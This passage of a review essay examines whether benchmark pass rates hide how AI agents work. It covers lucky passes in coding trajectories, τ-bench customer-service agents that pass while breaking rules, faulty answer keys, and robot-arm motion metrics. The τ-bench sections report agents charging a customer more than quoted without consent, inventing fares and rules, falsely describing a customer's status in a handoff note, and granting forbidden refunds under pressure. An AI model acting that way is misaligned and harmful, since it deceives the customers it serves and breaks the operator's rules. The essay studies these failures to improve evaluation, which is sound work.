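The human check doesn't fill this gap. The engineers judged whether an action was exploration or verification, and Sahoo and colleagues don't report asking anyone whether the Ideal trajectories were better than the Lucky ones.

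The reference graphs are also a problem, because AgentLens builds them only from passing runs and treats every passing run as an example to follow. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the available passes was lucky. Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs to test how much this matters. With a new selection of passes that left out the scored model's own runs, the lucky rate was 8.3%, and when they also removed lucky passes, it was 9.2%. The order of the models barely changed, so the rankings depend less on the choice of reference runs than the 10.7% figure does.

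Requiring five passing runs also excluded 13 of the 60 tasks. Agents seldom solved these tasks, so luck may matter most on them.

### Do lucky passes lead to anything worse?

Sahoo and colleagues do not show that lucky passes were worse on any later outcome. They suggest training one model on high-scoring passes and another on randomly chosen ones, then testing both on new tasks, but did not run the experiment.

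Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, ran a similar experiment with their own score. The score uses seven measures, including whether the agent's actions match its stated intentions and whether it changes approach after an error, and needs no reference graph. They scored 155,144 passing trajectories and, from those short enough to use, picked the 1,024 highest-scoring, the 1,024 lowest-scoring and 1,024 at random. They then trained the same model on each set. The model trained on the highest-scoring set solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than the models trained on the other two sets.

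This is the best evidence that the way an agent reaches a pass can matter later, but it has limits. Li and colleagues kept a measure only if it tended to rate passes above failures on the same task, so their score also depends partly on passing. The program had flagged 64% of the lowest-scoring trajectories for crude faults, such as stopping early or repeating the same failed command, compared with 14% of the random set and 1% of the highest-scoring set. Removing the flagged runs might achieve much of the benefit without a quality score. The later outcome was also a solve rate, so the result is evidence about which trajectories to imitate, but not about whether the low-scoring patches were any worse.

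Evidence from a smaller model is weaker. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used a model that could solve only about 1% of SWE-bench tasks, so the study measured how well it predicted the text of trajectories it hadn't seen. With 500 training examples, choosing high-quality trajectories rather than random ones made no clear difference. With 2,000, it reduced the prediction error by 3.6%, but only on test trajectories selected by the same quality score. On randomly chosen test trajectories, the errors were almost identical (0.3943 after training on the high-quality set and 0.3939 after training on the random one), and on low-quality trajectories the high-quality set did slightly worse. The model had become better at imitating a style, which doesn't show that it had become better at fixing bugs.

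### Longer trajectories and harder tasks

Trajectory length seems like an obvious process measure, since an agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem will presumably try more things. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed trajectories were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and suggested that stopping some runs early could reduce computing costs.

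*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, April 2026) found that failed runs, though longer overall, tend to be shorter than successful runs on the same task. The study used 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The study then compared successes with failures on each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks.

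An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two agents each attempt ten easy and ten hard tasks. The careful agent takes 30 steps on each easy task and 60 on each hard one, and passes nine easy and five hard tasks. The hasty agent takes 25 steps on each easy task and 50 on each hard one, and passes six easy tasks and one hard one.

| Average steps | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, all tasks | 40.7 | 55.0 |
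| Hasty agent, all tasks | 28.6 | 42.3 |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 58.3 | 53.6 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its passing runs because it fails mostly on hard tasks, which take more steps. Within each kind of task, passing runs across agents are longer than failed ones because the careful agent takes more steps and passes more often. Length has no effect on success here, since each agent takes the same number of steps on a given kind of task whether it passes or fails.

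Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that their comparison within tasks doesn't separate the effect of working longer from differences in the agents' ability, so it doesn't show that working longer helps. Isolating that effect would require comparing passes and failures by the same agent on the same task. They had only one run per agent on each task, but the five runs per task in Badertdinov and Golubev's control would allow this comparison.

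A rule that stopped long runs could therefore do harm, because it would mostly cut off attempts at hard tasks, including those about to succeed.

Mehtiyev and Assunção consider the structure of a trajectory a better guide to success than its length. Across the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on checking (0.50). Model strength could explain both correlations. The agents' models range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and a stronger model may check its work more and also write better patches, without the checking improving the patches. One agent, Trae with the Doubao model, spent 0.1% of its steps on checking and solved 78.5% of the tasks. A score that penalises missing verification would rate many of its passes poorly, even though the agent was among the best in the study.

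### "A win is a win"

If a tidy run and a chaotic run end in the same patch, the project that merges it gets the same code with the same faults, and its users never see the trajectory. If the patch is correct, it is hard to say what is wrong with the chaotic run. One could even argue that an agent able to recover from a string of bad guesses has shown a useful ability.

This seems right for a patch that somebody is going to use. A chaotic run may cost more, but the user can see that on the bill. If the patch might be faulty, reviewing it is more direct than reviewing how the agent wrote it.

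Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict future behaviour. This fits SWE-bench well, because developers fixed its bugs long ago and nobody will use the agents' patches. Two identical patches can support different predictions if one agent understood the bug and the other found the fix by chance. Sahoo and colleagues add that an agent relying on trial and error may do badly where tests are slow or mistakes are irreversible.

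The reply shows that process could carry information that the pass mark lacks, but not that any particular process score does. Running the agent again is also a simpler way to check for lucky passes. If a pass was lucky in the ordinary sense, the agent should often fail when it repeats the task, and we can count those failures without reading any trajectories.

Sahoo and colleagues report that, across the 47 tasks, the correlation between the share of failed attempts and the average quality of the passes was 0.00. If low-scoring passes were flukes, they should be more common on tasks that agents usually fail, so this result does not support that explanation. The test is rough because it averages over eight models.

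Repeated runs can't show whether an agent would still succeed under different conditions. An agent could pass the same task ten times out of ten using a method that works only in that project. Reading trajectories has the best chance of adding information here.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that flags patterns such as search loops and skipped checks, to suggest why a run failed and which runs a person should read first. For that purpose, a flag only has to be worth following up, even if it doesn't show that one passing run is better than another.

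### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could start with the existing AgentLens collection, which averages about five runs for each combination of model and task. For each lucky pass, they could check how often the same model passed the same task in its other runs, and do the same for Ideal passes.

A proper test would need new runs. Each agent would attempt a set of tasks about ten times, and the researchers would record its solve rate and process scores. They would then make changes that a sound approach should handle, such as renaming files and functions, moving the agent to a different scaffold, or planting a related bug elsewhere in the project. The agents would try again, graded by stricter hidden tests.

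The researchers would compare combinations of agent and task that had the same solve rate in the first round, and check whether those with more lucky passes did worse in the second. If they didn't match on solve rate, they would credit the process score with information already in the pass-or-fail result. They also couldn't compare a lucky pass with an Ideal one by the same agent on the same task, because both runs come from the same system and so predict the same future performance.

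Two runs by one agent can produce different code, so the quality of the patches is a separate question from how the agent worked. Maintainers could review Lucky and Ideal patches for the same issue without knowing which was which.

The experiment is within reach of a well-funded laboratory. Suppose the combinations with mostly Ideal passes solve 80% of the altered tasks and those with mostly lucky passes solve 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

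7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 runs

The true number would be higher, because runs on the same task tend to resemble each other. The runs would also have to cover varied tasks, since ten tasks accounted for 63% of the lucky passes in AgentLens.

If the two groups did equally well, the score would add no predictive value to the solve rate, and evaluators could stop using it to rank agents. If the lucky group did worse, the score would have that value, but a developer who wanted to improve agents by raising it would still need a trial showing that this improves the repairs. Such a trial could vary reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 13% of runs at the lowest setting they tested and 67% at the highest.

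## Customer-service agents that complete the task while breaking the rules

Following company rules can be part of a customer-service agent's task. An airline may require the agent to ask before charging a card, for example, whereas software maintainers may not care how an agent arrived at a correct patch. Much of the evidence on whether customer-service agents follow such rules comes from τ-bench.

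### A customer, a rulebook and a database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and 115 tasks set in an online shop.

In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent reads the company's rulebook, talks to the customer and uses tools to look up or change records. The software enforces some rules, for example by rejecting a card that isn't in the customer's profile, but leaves the agent to apply others, such as the limit on free checked bags.

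One shop customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64:

reward = database matches the answer key (1 or 0) × required information given (1 or 0)

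The grader checks nothing else in the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a pass might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good result, since an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. They accepted this because it made grading fast and objective. The benchmark was also hard enough without stricter checks, as GPT-4o passed only about 61% of the shop tasks.

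### Passing every time

A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and passes c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = ways to choose k of the c passes ÷ ways to choose k of the n attempts

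Suppose an agent passes four attempts out of five. The five attempts form ten pairs, and both attempts pass in six of them, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% pass rate would give 64%, which is too high on average because chance variation in a measured rate inflates its square. The agent's pass^5 is zero because it failed once.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. But pass^k measures consistency only in what the grader checks, so an agent that never asks for the customer's consent in any of the eight attempts can still have a perfect pass^8.

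### Comparing what an agent read, said and did

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for rule-breaking and misinformation in attempts that had passed. They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each task, and a judge model (also GPT-5) then read the transcripts. It made four checks for consistency:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
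|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the agent read and what it said | Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | Kimi invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Policy compliance | The rules and what the agent did | GPT-5 offered compensation that the rules did not allow |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said and what it did | Mistral agreed to transfer a customer to a human and didn't |

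The judge also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question.

In one Mistral case, a customer named Omar Rossi wanted to upgrade a flight. The agent estimated the extra cost at $69 without looking up the fare, and Rossi agreed to pay that from his gift card. The agent then charged him $209 for the upgrade. The database ended in the expected state, so the attempt passed. Cao and colleagues also say the agent invented the original fare of $131, because the record showed a payment of $161. They may be wrong about this, since the system's charge of $209 equals the new price of $340 minus $131. Either way, the agent broke the rules by charging Rossi without proper consent.

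In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and asked GPT-5 for compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a "Gold member". GPT-5 passed because it hadn't changed the database. A colleague who trusted the note might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

### From 68% to 16%

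Cao and colleagues then recalculated the success rates with a gate, a rule that cancels a pass if the agent violates any of the six conditions:

gated success = pass × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × customer's wishes respected × questions answered

Each term is 1 or 0, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Cao and colleagues count a success as corrupt if it passes the original grader but not the gate. Mistral's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.16, so the corrupt share of its successes was:

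(0.68 − 0.16) ÷ 0.68 = 76%

| | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, original success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Shop, gated success rate | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Shop, corrupt share of successes | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline, original success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, gated success rate | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Airline, corrupt share of successes | 27% | 38% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before the gate and lower after it. Consistency fell even more, with GPT-5's pass^4 dropping from 58% to 24% and the other two models' falling below 5%, although GPT-5 had at least one clean success in four attempts on 87% of the tasks.

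The models also tended to fail in different ways. In the airline cases, 48% of Kimi's violations involved misstating the rules and 30% involved breaking them. It repeatedly offered to refund customers with a travel certificate, which the software rejects for changes to a booking, and then used a gift card without asking. Mistral more often got facts wrong, including refund totals and, in one case, a flight that did not exist. GPT-5's violations were more varied, and it was the only model that broke the rules more often than it misstated them. These profiles are rough because each is based on 32 to 63 cases.

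Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases themselves and agreed with the judge on about 95% of them. The problem also occurs outside τ-bench. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which the agents broke rules in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

### Tasks that fail agents for good work

τ-bench also fails agents that did nothing wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task at Amazon and estimated that errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. In one airline task, the answer key expects the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that follows the rules fails.

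Many of the customers' scripts are also too vague, including 31 of the 50 airline scripts. For example, a customer with two credit cards may ask to pay with "the credit card" when the answer key accepts only one of them.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, added detail to the scripts and ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks:

| | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
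|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Its last place may have been due to chance, since each score comes from about 150 attempts and has a standard error of about four percentage points. The score increases are too large to be due to chance, but the more detailed scripts may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

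SABER's main finding is that mistakes in changing records matter far more than mistakes in looking them up. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of changes and look-ups in each attempt with those in a reference solution. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each additional difference in changes cut the odds of passing by 87%, while a difference in look-ups had no clear effect. But the grader compares databases, and only changes can alter a database, so the result largely follows from how the grader works. The result doesn't mean that what an agent says is unimportant to the customer.

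The broken tasks also distort estimates of how much a safeguard helps. SABER includes a tool that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. The full tool raised GPT-5's score by 17 points on the original airline tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 5 points on the original tasks and 8 on the corrected ones.

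Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the airline tasks before learning of Amazon's review. Of the 25 tasks they found faulty, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Both flagged the same 20 as faulty, compared with 12 expected by chance.

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the 13 agents averaged only 1.6% on those tasks. They began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, so they may have removed some that were merely hard. But their agreement with Amazon's team suggests that most of the 25 were broken.

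The original benchmark understated what agents could do and overstated how well they followed the rules. These errors affect different attempts and do not cancel out. Correcting an answer key can turn an unfair failure into a pass, but it does not address a misquoted price in an attempt that already passed.

### Agents that give in to pressure

In some tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the rules forbid. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 such tasks from the 25 they considered sound and used a judge model to find attempts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

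An agent that issues a forbidden refund changes the database, so it will normally fail the task. The success rate counts that failure the same as forgetting to add a bag, so it hides how often an agent gives away money. A company whose real customers push harder than the simulated ones would lose more money with an agent that is easier to persuade.

The fourfold figure is imprecise, because five attempts at 13 tasks give only 65 attempts per agent. Both models are also old by now.

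### Corrupt successes that the benchmark caused

If the answer key is right, an agent that makes a forbidden change to the records and doesn't undo it will end with the wrong database and fail. If such an attempt passes, the key must contain the same forbidden change. This appears to have happened in one of the corrupt successes Cao and colleagues list, where Mistral changed a passenger's destination from LaGuardia to JFK, although the rules forbid changing a destination. Kirgis and colleagues list a task whose key requires a forbidden change of destination, and Cuadron and colleagues corrected a key that switched a booking to JFK.

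Mistral did break the rule in that case, but an agent that followed it would have failed the task. Tasks like this raise the share of rule-breakers among passing agents by excluding those that behaved properly.

A wrong answer key can also turn a plain failure into a corrupt success. A customer named Liam Khan wanted to fly out a day later and upgrade three people to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted $474 because it had used the price of one person's flights as the price for all three. He agreed, but Mistral never made the change. The answer key specified no change, so the attempt passed. Cuadron and colleagues had already found that this key was wrong because the agent should have moved the outbound flight. With their correction, Mistral would have failed.

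The simulated customer also causes some violations. In one GPT-5 case, a customer with a family emergency accepted a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for this, but they count the missing change against Mistral in Khan's conversation, which ended the same way. Khan's conversation would still have been a corrupt success because of the misquoted price.

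Results from Princeton University suggest roughly how much flawed tasks could affect overall success rates. In *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 13 agents passed an average of 62% of their attempts at 26 sound tasks. In *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, the average was 44% on all 50 tasks. If both averages cover the same agents, they passed about 25% of their attempts at the 24 flawed tasks, and those passes made up about 27% of the total.

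If that share held for GPT-5's 120 or so airline passes in Cao and colleagues' study, about 32 of them would have been on flawed tasks. GPT-5 had 32 corrupt successes, so flawed tasks could, in the most extreme case, account for all of them. They could not account for all of Mistral's, because only about 22 of its 80 passes would have been on flawed tasks. Even if all 22 were corrupt, at least 41 of the other 58 passes, or about 70%, were also corrupt.

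The extreme case is unlikely, because telling a customer the wrong departure time is a violation regardless of the answer key. Princeton's judge found violations in about 19% of attempts across all tasks and 14% of attempts at the sound ones. If the corrupt shares fell in the same proportion, GPT-5's would drop from 27% to about 20% and Mistral's from 78% to about 58%.

These estimates are crude because Princeton's violation rates cover failed attempts as well as passes, and Cao and colleagues seem to have used tasks from a later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench. Cuadron and colleagues found that the airline errors persisted in that version. Running the gate on the corrected tasks would give much better estimates.

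### One violation, however small

The gate gives charging a customer three times the agreed amount the same weight as leaving out a detail of the rules. In many of the corrupt successes, the agent said something wrong but did not break a rule in what it did. The airline cases can be separated using Cao and colleagues' counts:

| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (approximate) | 120 | 96 | 80 |
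| Corrupt successes | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Corrupt successes with a policy-compliance violation | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| These as a share of passes | 11% | 15% | 29% |

Policy compliance also covers minor faults, such as transferring a customer to a human unnecessarily. But false statements can be as harmful as forbidden actions. If an agent tells a passenger that a flight leaves six hours earlier than it does, the passenger may have a long wait at the airport.

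Each added condition also makes a gate stricter. If an agent violated each of six conditions in 5% of its passes, independently of the others, about 26% of its passes would fail the gate (1 − 0.95⁶). GPT-5's corrupt share is about that high, but this does not imply that any single fault occurred in a quarter of its successes.

Some violations depend on a debatable reading of the rules. The airline forbids flight changes on basic-economy bookings but lets passengers upgrade to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. Cao and colleagues marked a Kimi attempt as corrupt because the agent didn't mention the upgrade exception when it said that basic economy can't be modified. Claude Opus 4.5 used that exception to help a customer, and the benchmark failed it for doing so. An agent could therefore be marked corrupt for leaving out the exception and fail the benchmark for using it. The blogger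 thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's report that the model stopped using the loophole when the intent of the rules was made more explicit.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the gate does not account for severity and suggest weighting violations by risk. Rabanser and colleagues' risk score is one way to do this. It would distinguish Rossi's $209 charge from a missing detail, though an airline and its passengers might choose different weights.

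A strict gate still makes sense for some purposes. A company deciding whether to let an agent charge cards without supervision might reasonably reject any attempt with a false price or missing consent. But the gated score would be less informative if most violations were incomplete explanations of the company's baggage rules.

### Newer models and repaired tasks

The three models in Cao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and the best agents in Princeton's results do much better on the sound airline tasks. The top three passed 78.5% to 83.1% of attempts, and the judge found violations in 1% to 3% of all their attempts. These violation rates can't be compared directly with the 27% rate of corrupt success, because Princeton's judge looked for a different set of violations from the gate's six conditions.

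Across all 13 agents, success and compliance rose together, with a correlation of about 0.92. Part of the correlation comes from the grader, since a forbidden change to the database usually causes a failure. Stronger models may also be better at both the task and the rules. Schultzberg's warning about comparing benchmarks across models applies here too. The correlation is weak evidence that raising an agent's success rate with a new prompt will also make it follow the rules more often.

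Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, repairs many of the tasks, including corrections from Amazon's review and from Anthropic. The project's code page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, lists more than 75 fixes in total, including the removal of incorrect expected actions. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on τ²-bench's airline tasks in October 2026, at 80.2%, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* (2026).

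The new version also has a harder set of banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2, the best model in March, passed 25.5% of these tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Barres reports in *news* that the best first-attempt score had reached 37.4% by May.

The banking grader still checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database. An agent that freezes the right card and opens the right dispute can pass even if it misstates the bank's rules to the customer.

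## Robot arms with equal success and different motion

A robot can handle an object badly and still put it in the right place. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that had to move a bowl onto a plate. When the researchers changed the camera angle, the arm dropped the bowl, picked it up again and finished the job. The attempt counted as a success because the bowl ended up on the plate, though a real china bowl might have broken.

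Most manipulation benchmarks compare robot policies, the learned programs that turn a robot's observations into movements. They grade each policy only by whether the objects end up where they should be.

### Twenty trials and a wide margin

Trials on real robots are slow, partly because somebody has to reset the scene after each one, so researchers often run only a few. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable a success rate from so few trials can be. A policy called π0.5 succeeded in 65% of 300 attempts to grasp a letter-shaped block. In three separate batches of 20 attempts, it succeeded in 75%, 55% and 75%.

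That spread is about what chance predicts:

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

The 95% margin is therefore about 21 percentage points either way. Cutting it to five points would take about 350 trials.

Xu and colleagues tried to get more out of each batch by adding 1,000 simulated attempts. They also simulated the same 20 set-ups that the real robot had faced, and used the difference to correct the simulation:

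estimate = simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

The three estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, much closer together than before. Their closeness may have been luck. The simulation and the real robot disagreed on 19 of the 60 paired attempts, and with that much disagreement the formula has a standard error of about 12 points, no better than using 20 real attempts alone.

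### Success weighted by path length

Researchers who study robot navigation tried early on to include efficiency in the score. A working group, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure:

SPL = average of [success × shortest path ÷ the longer of (path taken, shortest path)]

Success is recorded as 1 or 0, then weighted by how direct the robot's route was. If the shortest route to the goal is 10 metres and the robot arrives after travelling 20, the attempt scores 0.5. A robot that never arrives scores 0, however well it moved.

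SPL (success weighted by path length) can also hide differences in behavior, because it combines success and path efficiency into one number. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. A robot that takes the perfect route half the time and fails to arrive the other half gets the same score, though most people waiting for a delivery would prefer the first robot. Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to report other measures with SPL, including contacts with obstacles and energy used.

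SPL also ignores some kinds of inefficiency. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that a robot can turn on the spot without losing points, and that scores are not comparable between datasets with very different route lengths. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path may be slower than a longer one with gentler turns. Even so, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric.

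The shortest acceptable path is harder to identify for an arm packing a box, so manipulation researchers tend to report motion separately from success.

### Measuring how two arms move

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated benchmark of eight tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded more than 3,000 demonstrations. The researchers trained and compared six policies, including π0.5 and the smaller ACT, which learns each task separately.

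For each attempt they recorded the distance the robot's hands travelled, how often the robot hit its surroundings or itself, and how often an object slipped from its grip. They also recorded jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes. For four successive hand positions, recorded Δt seconds apart:

jerk = |x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁| ÷ Δt³

A robot hand whose position reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres at equal time intervals has zero jerk. If the readings are instead 0, 0, 0 and 1 centimetres, taken 0.05 seconds apart, its jerk is 80 m/s³.

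Finally, they divided each task into stages and measured how many the robot completed.

### Two policies that packed the box about equally often

On the Pack Box task, π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates but moved very differently:

| Average per attempt | π0.5 | ACT | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 48% | successes only |
| Path length | 4.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.3 m |
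| Jerk | 27.6 m/s³ | 6.8 m/s³ | 28.2 m/s³ |
| Collisions with surroundings | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Collisions with itself | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Slips | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Lift Tray gave a similar result. π0.5 succeeded 32% of the time and ACT 26%, but π0.5 had about five times the jerk (31.3 against 6.1 m/s³) and moved its hands 3.5 times as far (4.8 m against 1.4 m).

The success rates may be less equal than they look. Each has a margin of error of about 14 points, so π0.5's true success rate on Pack Box could be anywhere from 26 points above ACT's to 14 points below it. The differences in jerk and path length are far too large to be due to chance.

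It is less clear that π0.5 handled the box worse. The margins of error for collisions and slips overlap on Pack Box, though on Lift Tray π0.5 averaged about twice as many collisions as ACT. The people who packed the box moved the robot with as much jerk as π0.5 did. Wang and colleagues attribute the human jerk to small corrections people make when they control a robot remotely, and ACT's smoothness to how it generates movements rather than to better control.

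The difference in distance explains part of the difference in jerk. A movement 2.7 times as large, made in the same time, has 2.7 times the jerk. On Pack Box, π0.5 moved 2.7 times as far as ACT in roughly the same number of steps, so distance could account for much of the fourfold difference in jerk.

A bigger problem is that the policies' averages include failed attempts, which made up about half of all attempts on Pack Box and more than half on Lift Tray. A policy that fails by freezing until time runs out will have lower average jerk than one that keeps trying. The averages therefore can't show how differently the two policies moved when they succeeded.

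Policies may move more alike when they both succeed. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the hand paths of four policies in 15,000 simulated attempts, using a distance measure that allows for differences in timing. When two policies both succeeded from the same starting point, their paths were typically 1.2 centimetres apart, compared with 3.8 centimetres when only one succeeded. But Higham and colleagues, looking only at successes, found cases where policies coped about equally well with a disturbance, such as a new camera angle, even though their motion changed by very different amounts.

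Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best on only 34 of 104 other comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. But a policy picked at random from the six would be best on about 17, so the most successful policies did better than chance. Many of the comparisons also overlap, since a hand that travels further usually needs more joint movement.

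### Progress among policies that almost always fail

Success rates give little information about policies that hardly ever succeed. Four of the six policies packed the box in at most 12% of attempts, but their average progress through the stages ranged from 7% to 35%. The two that made the least progress, GR00T and X-VLA, completed no stage in 66% and 58% of attempts, respectively.

This information can help a developer decide what to fix. Xu and colleagues tested policies on putting a peg in a hole, where the best one succeeded 3% of the time:

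| | Grasped the peg | Aligned it | Inserted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47% | 19% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 39% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers suspected that π0.5 could not see the hole precisely enough, so they replaced only the part of the model that processes images. The modified model grasped the peg in 67% of attempts and aligned it in 32%. With only the success rate, they would have had no reason to look at alignment.

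A customer can't use a peg that is lined up but not inserted, so progress can't replace success as a measure. The stages used to measure progress may also miss valid ways of doing the task. On the Lift Pot task in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 52% of attempts but averaged 41% progress. If every success counted as full progress, the average would be at least 52%, so some successful attempts must have skipped stages or completed them in ways the software did not recognise.

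Failures can also differ in how much harm they might do. GR00T stacked two blocks in 4% of attempts, and another policy, Diffusion Policy, did so in 6%. But GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per attempt, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy. A developer would want to know this before first trying either policy on a real robot.

### A stability score that rewards standing still

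Xu and colleagues also score how steadily a policy moves. An action here is the command that the policy sends to the robot at each step:

stability = exp(−average size of the change from one action to the next)

The score is always between 0 and 1, and higher is meant to be better. If the average change is 0.2, stability is 0.82.

A robot that repeats one command for the whole attempt has an average change of zero, so it gets a perfect score of 1 even if it never moves. Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring only successful attempts, but the formula still gives higher scores to policies that do little at each step.

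The score also depends on how often the policy sends commands. Suppose the actions are target positions and a second policy makes the same movement with twice as many commands. Each change is half as large, so the average change falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and stability rises from 0.82 to 0.90. If the actions are displacements from the current position instead, the changes shrink to about a quarter of their original size and stability rises to 0.95. Xu and colleagues recorded each policy at its own control frequency, so differences in their scores may be due to frequency alone rather than smoothness.

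Because stability is scored only on successful attempts, it can't support one of their conclusions. On a task that involved turning an object, π0.5 had a success rate of 10% and a stability of 0.90. They take the 0.90 as evidence that most of its attempts were smooth turns in the wrong direction or about the wrong axis, but it measures smoothness only in the one attempt in ten that worked.

Stability also did not predict which policies would cope with new conditions. On a switch-flipping task, π0.5 had a stability of 0.98 and succeeded 79% of the time, while another policy, DP3, had a stability of 0.95 and succeeded 85% of the time. Under severe changes in lighting, π0.5's success rate fell to 11%, while DP3's fell only to 83%. This is probably because DP3 uses a three-dimensional map of points rather than ordinary images, so lighting hardly affects it. When the researchers moved the camera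 instead, DP3 fell to 25% and π0.5 to 38%.

Some of these flaws are easy to fix. *StairVLA* (2026) adjusts jerk for the duration and size of the movement. Without that adjustment, performing the same movement at half speed cuts its jerk to an eighth. The paper also reports a stop ratio, the share of the active period in which the hand moves at less than one centimetre per second. This would expose a robot that looked smooth because it kept pausing.

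### Do smoother movements lead to anything better?

The usual practical argument for low jerk is that abrupt movements wear out the machine. Higham and colleagues cite earlier work for this link but did not measure wear, and neither did the simulated comparisons of π0.5 and ACT. Finding out whether a fourfold difference in jerk leads to more repairs would take a long trial on real arms.

Collisions and slips are closer to actual damage, but counting them doesn't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. Some contact may even be part of the task. The people who demonstrated the valve task averaged 6.4 collisions with their surroundings, although they all turned the valve successfully.

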